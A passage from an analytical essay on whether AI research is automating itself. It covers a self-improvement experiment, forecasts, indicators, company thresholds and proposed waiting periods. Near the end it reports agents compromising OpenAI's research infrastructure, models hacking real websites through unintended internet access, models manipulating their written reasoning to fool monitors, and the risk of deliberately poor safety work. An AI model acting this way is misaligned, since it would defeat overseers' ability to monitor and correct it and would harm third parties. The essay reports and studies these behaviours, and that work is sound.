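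In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them set a new best grade, together raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI's commercial agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Of two further runs, one produced two accepted rewrites and the other produced four.

The original agent always built on its best solution so far. By the end of the main run, the agent had five broad strategies, ranging from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it switched to a different one and continued from the best solution. It had also stopped rereading its whole history before each step, which made its prompts between seven and about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for research. It repaired a test script that crashed whenever a single case failed. It also added a rule against choosing lucky high scores, but the rule never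 changed its choices.

These are changes a good engineer would make, and they also helped on tasks the outer loop had never used for grading. But the final version did best on only two of four outside benchmarks, while an earlier version from step 47 did best on the other two, including weather forecasting. The outer agent's success rate didn't obviously rise either. It found its first two improvements within six attempts, its last two took 16 and 22 attempts, and the final 14 attempts produced nothing. With only seven successes, this isn't strong evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't look like acceleration.

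The main run couldn't show a strengthening loop, because Weco AI's human-engineered agent did all the rewriting. The research agent got better, but nobody used it to make the next improvement.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate "ignition test". They put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop, ran it three times for 50 steps, and did the same with the human-engineered agent. Both started from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40, which would be a large advantage if it were real, but three runs each are too few to tell. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

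That leaves open whether the feedback loop would strengthen or fade, even for scaffolds, which are far quicker to improve than models. Having a model train a better successor would be a much stronger test, but each step would cost far more.

### Five forecasts

Cotra concludes from METR's finding that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The argument starts from the fourfold to ninefold labour uplift needed to double the pace of progress. Since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, Cotra thinks the uplift must by now be higher, perhaps tenfold.

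By the same reasoning, it would be hard to keep accelerating. Suppose research staff grow 2.4-fold a year and algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before. Research labour then has to grow by 2.4³, or about 14-fold a year, to hold the new pace. Hiring provides a factor of 2.4, so the uplift from AI has to grow almost sixfold every year. If it grows more slowly, progress slows again. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of about four in March and 12 by the autumn. That growth would be fast enough, but the two figures come from different informal polls. Cotra's extrapolation therefore requires the uplift to keep growing at a rate it may have reached once.

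Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks it will match the best experts in every field by 2030 at the latest. The forecast assumes that the same persistence that worked in mathematics will work in AI research, and that automating this research will compress a great deal of progress into a single year. It doesn't require *r* to stay above 1, because a large initial jump followed by a slowly fading loop could be enough to reach that level by 2030. Patel's forecast is therefore less sensitive to the growth model than Cotra's extrapolation.

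In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Clark imagines telling a system to make a better version of itself and having it do so completely autonomously. His forecast assumes that current trends in AI's abilities continue or speed up. It covers automation but not how much better the successor would be, so it could prove right even if each new model were only slightly better than the last and took longer to build.

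Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagree about whether the feedback loop would strengthen or fade. In a discussion with Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo put the probability that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and he expects weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once progress speeds up. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

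Erdil says they differ mainly in how much they believe that a loop can run on software alone through many orders of magnitude, with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil, who worked on the chess estimate of *r*, thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence in such a loop. Davidson and Houlden are closer to Erdil than to Kokotajlo on the speed of the loop. By a rough calculation, their model gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the central scenario in AI 2027, a 2025 forecast that Kokotajlo helped write.

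The two forecasts are closer than the dates suggest. If Clark's 60% chance of automation by the end of 2028 is right, and the loop then has even odds of strengthening, the chance of both is 30%, which is nearer to Erdil's figure than to Kokotajlo's. Raising those odds to 90% gives 54%. Erdil and Kokotajlo could therefore agree about how soon AI will do the research and still disagree this much about what happens next. Both think that even a 20% chance is high enough to need a plan.

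## How would outsiders notice, and what could slow or redirect the work?

Outsiders relying only on public information would probably notice a strengthening feedback loop late. The best sign would be progress that keeps getting faster while a company's chips and staff grow at their usual rates, but companies keep most of those figures private. Companies' voluntary restraints have probably delayed their work by only days or weeks so far. Compulsory waits of two or three months could delay it more, especially if the loop does strengthen.

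Noticing late would matter because, as AISI points out, faster research could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safety measures. Each generation of models also shapes the next more as AI systems do more of the work.

### Early signs and late signs

Suppose a company measures every quarter how much more efficiently it can train a model to a fixed error. Gains of 1.3 times in each of three quarters would be ordinary progress, a little under threefold a year. Gains of 1.3, 1.8 and then 1.4 times would look like a burst. Gains of 1.3, 1.5 and then 1.8 times would suggest a strengthening feedback loop, unless the company had also been adding chips for experiments faster than usual.

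Toner and colleagues rate only three measures as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: this one, the length of the tasks that models can complete, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies.

Toner and colleagues also propose testing models at four levels of research work: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of a whole research programme. Test results can give early warning because a model can usually do a task before a company relies on it. But in January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. InnovationEval and RSI Bench have since begun to test how well models come up with ideas. Progress at the highest level may not show up until shortly before full automation, so they suggest timing how long models take to move from each level to the next.

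Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's 186-page document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. A model that already scores 98% on a test can gain only two more points, however much it improves.

Signs from inside the companies tend to come later, but they reflect real use of AI. A company that expected to automate engineering soon might lay off junior research engineers while still hiring scientists. It might also give more of its chips to AI-designed experiments, or its staff might intervene less often in agents' work. Toner and colleagues also suggest estimating the share of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. Staffing is probably the slowest sign to appear, since agents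 could sideline researchers well before a company changes whom it employs.

### What only the companies can see

| Sign | What would suggest a strengthening loop | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores | each new internal model brings a bigger gain, or arrives sooner | scores of released models |
| Share of research done by AI | a rising share that includes choosing experiments | whatever the company publishes |
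| Computing power for research | faster progress without faster growth in chips | rough estimates |
| Time between models | shorter gaps with equal or larger gains | release dates |

Outsiders who watch only a public capability index can miss a model's lead in doing AI research, as Anthropic's August report shows. The report disclosed a "Model 2" intended only for internal use. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The newer Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview, so small differences on this test may not mean much, but Model 2's lead of at least eight points is harder to dismiss.

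The share of research done by AI is also hard to interpret from a few published numbers. Chan and colleagues cite two figures for Anthropic, 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through them reaches 100% in November 2027, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve reaches 92% in January 2027. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Monthly figures would soon rule out some of these projections.

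Estimates of research computing power are rougher still. Epoch AI estimated the share of R&D computing power that the Chinese company MiniMax used for final training runs in 2025. Excluding video models, the 90% confidence interval was 6.4% to 23.5%. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, so an outsider could easily miss a large shift of chips towards experiments.

Release dates are public, but a company that values its best model mainly for the research it can do has a reason not to release it. Toner and colleagues would therefore track the gap between the models a company uses internally and the ones it sells.

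### Who gets to look?

OpenAI already publishes some of this voluntarily. In November, it reported on the cost of its agents relative to its staff, how researchers divide their time, how many experiments they run, and its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. In September, it had said that it and its competitors should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

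Toner and colleagues explain that voluntary reports tend to be patchy because some indicators take a lot of work to collect, disclosing others would help competitors, and a company looking for investors can publish the flattering ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 require some transparency from AI developers but do little to reveal how far companies have automated their research.

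Companies could give governments the detailed figures and the public a summary. But some workshop participants with government experience said that companies share a lot with officials informally, and that a legal duty to disclose might lead them to send everything through their lawyers. A fixed list of indicators could also go out of date within a year. Toner and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers as well, because most existing laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and automating AI research very fast is legal.

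For now, outside evaluators depend on what the companies let them see. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview, all from Anthropic. METR had ten business days to test the model, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. By November METR had far more access, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report.

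Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of the result. He points to METR's close ties to the industry, the missing evidence, and Anthropic's plan to go public about two weeks later at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's incentives were mixed. Investors might well pay more for a company whose research is accelerating, but the same finding brought Anthropic closer to a danger threshold it had set for itself. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would at least let someone read the whole report without Anthropic's permission.

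### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each specified how much automation of AI research would call for stronger precautions. According to Cotra, the test in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

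OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has one threshold for accelerating AI development and another for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

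| Company | Pace that meets the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | twice as fast | the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | substantially faster, for example twice | 2020–2024 |
| OpenAI ("Critical"), April 2025 | five times as fast for several months | 2024 |

If AI made a company's models improve three times as fast as before, the company would therefore have passed Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's example, but not OpenAI's upper threshold. OpenAI's lower threshold looks much closer to being reached. OpenAI says its "automated research intern" can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, which sounds a lot like a good engineering assistant.

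In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra thinks METR's assessment shows that it already has. That is a natural reading, but the baseline is disputable because METR compared the past year with an average over the preceding period, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 20% above that average, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But Anthropic's expectations also count under the policy, so a confident forecast could be enough to meet the threshold.

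METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because models should cross an early warning threshold before they become dangerous.

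METR had been harsher about Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

Mowshowitz doubts that the companies will treat their thresholds as binding. If a model crosses one but seems harmless, he expects the company to reword the rule or find a way around it. He also expects a company to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't technically crossed a threshold. Anthropic had already reworded its threshold for automated research by August, and Mowshowitz found the new version harder to parse but acceptable. Such rules were meant to commit companies before they had a product to release, and frequent rewording weakens that commitment.

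### Two weeks or three months?

Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, a measure aimed directly at the feedback loop. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the wait on 30 November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also proposed a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. The proposed law would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training.

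How much a wait slows the loop depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose the next model needs 120 days of research with the current one, and a new model would make that research *s* times as fast:

| *s* | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 80 days | 85 days | 110 days |
| 3 | 40 days | 49 days | 100 days |
| 10 | 12 days | 25 days | 93 days |

A wait of *w* days delays the work by *w* · (1 − 1/*s*) days, provided the old model can't finish it within the wait. If *s* is 1.5, Anthropic's two-week wait delays it by less than five days. In an explosion, a 90-day wait would stretch a 12-day cycle to three months, because no model could start helping to build its successor until the wait ended. Long waits therefore cause fairly little delay if the loop is weak, but slow development a lot if it is strong. The obvious loophole is the phrase "much stronger",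 since a company could move forward in many small steps that each fall short of it.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Much of the gap between six weeks and a few days is probably because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors aren't waiting. A company can still benefit from its own delay if it spends the time on security, which was part of the reason Amodei gave.

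Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), has called for a pause in algorithmic progress. This would stop the software loop, but AI would still improve, because growth in computing power would still provide about half of the usual progress. A pause would also be very hard to enforce, because small experiments like Karpathy's need few chips and a better training method can be a few lines of code. An inspector could much more easily find the buildings full of chips that large training runs need.

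*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. To enforce a waiting period, such tools would have to show what a company had used a model for internally, which probably means inspecting its logs. Toner and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. They suggest that governments consider gathering intelligence on foreign companies that won't cooperate.

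David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules that protect it from competitors, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The criticism seems partly fair for compulsory audits and risk assessments, since a company with billions in revenue can pay for them more easily than a start-up can. It applies less well to the waiting period, because a wait most hurts the company with the strongest model, which in late 2026 was often Anthropic.

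### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

Limits on a single model can leave the total amount of research almost unchanged. OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August it found early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so it allowed work on Astra only in more secure environments.

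In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats this as a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. That is a little unfair, because the August restriction was meant to secure one model, not to slow research. The measurement also covers just one week of reinforcement learning, and experiments on weaker models may have taught OpenAI less than the ones it gave up. But it is the best public evidence on how a waiting period might work. During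 a 90-day wait, a company would almost certainly give the same chips to its older models, so research would continue without the new model's help.

### Could agents do safety research instead?

OpenAI says an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, in which agents far outperformed two human researchers, suggests that this can work when people supply a good measure of success. But OpenAI also says that it can't assume safety will keep pace with capabilities, and that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

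Safety research can speed up and still fall behind capabilities research. If agents made capabilities research twice as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast, the next model would arrive in half the time, and safety researchers would get only three-quarters as much work done on each generation as before. They would need a third more people, agents or chips to make up the difference.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, sees a circular argument in an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them to build defences, including against dangerous AI. But Pachocki also writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. The two positions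 are compatible if today's models can already do a lot of useful safety work, but the argument is circular if only much stronger models can.

Safety research also has an unusual problem with its evaluators, because the agents doing the research may be the ones it is meant to control. Anthropic's risk report considers whether a model might deliberately do poor safety work or undermine a particular project. Companies look for this partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Pachocki says this method is getting less reliable, because models are learning to manipulate their written reasoning and can do more without writing any. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages that the company has to supervise, which gives them a reason to make it look acceptable.

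Companies can miss much cruder problems too. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests.

Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general. According to The Next Web, OpenAI already uses an extra 20% of computing power for safety monitoring. Restrictions could free more computing power for safety work. By the same arithmetic as before, the August restriction on Astra freed about 15% of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but most of it went to other models. OpenAI suggests that debates about the pace of AI should cover what happens to chips freed by new controls. A company could promise in advance to use them for safety research, and an evaluator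 with access to its allocation records could check whether it did.
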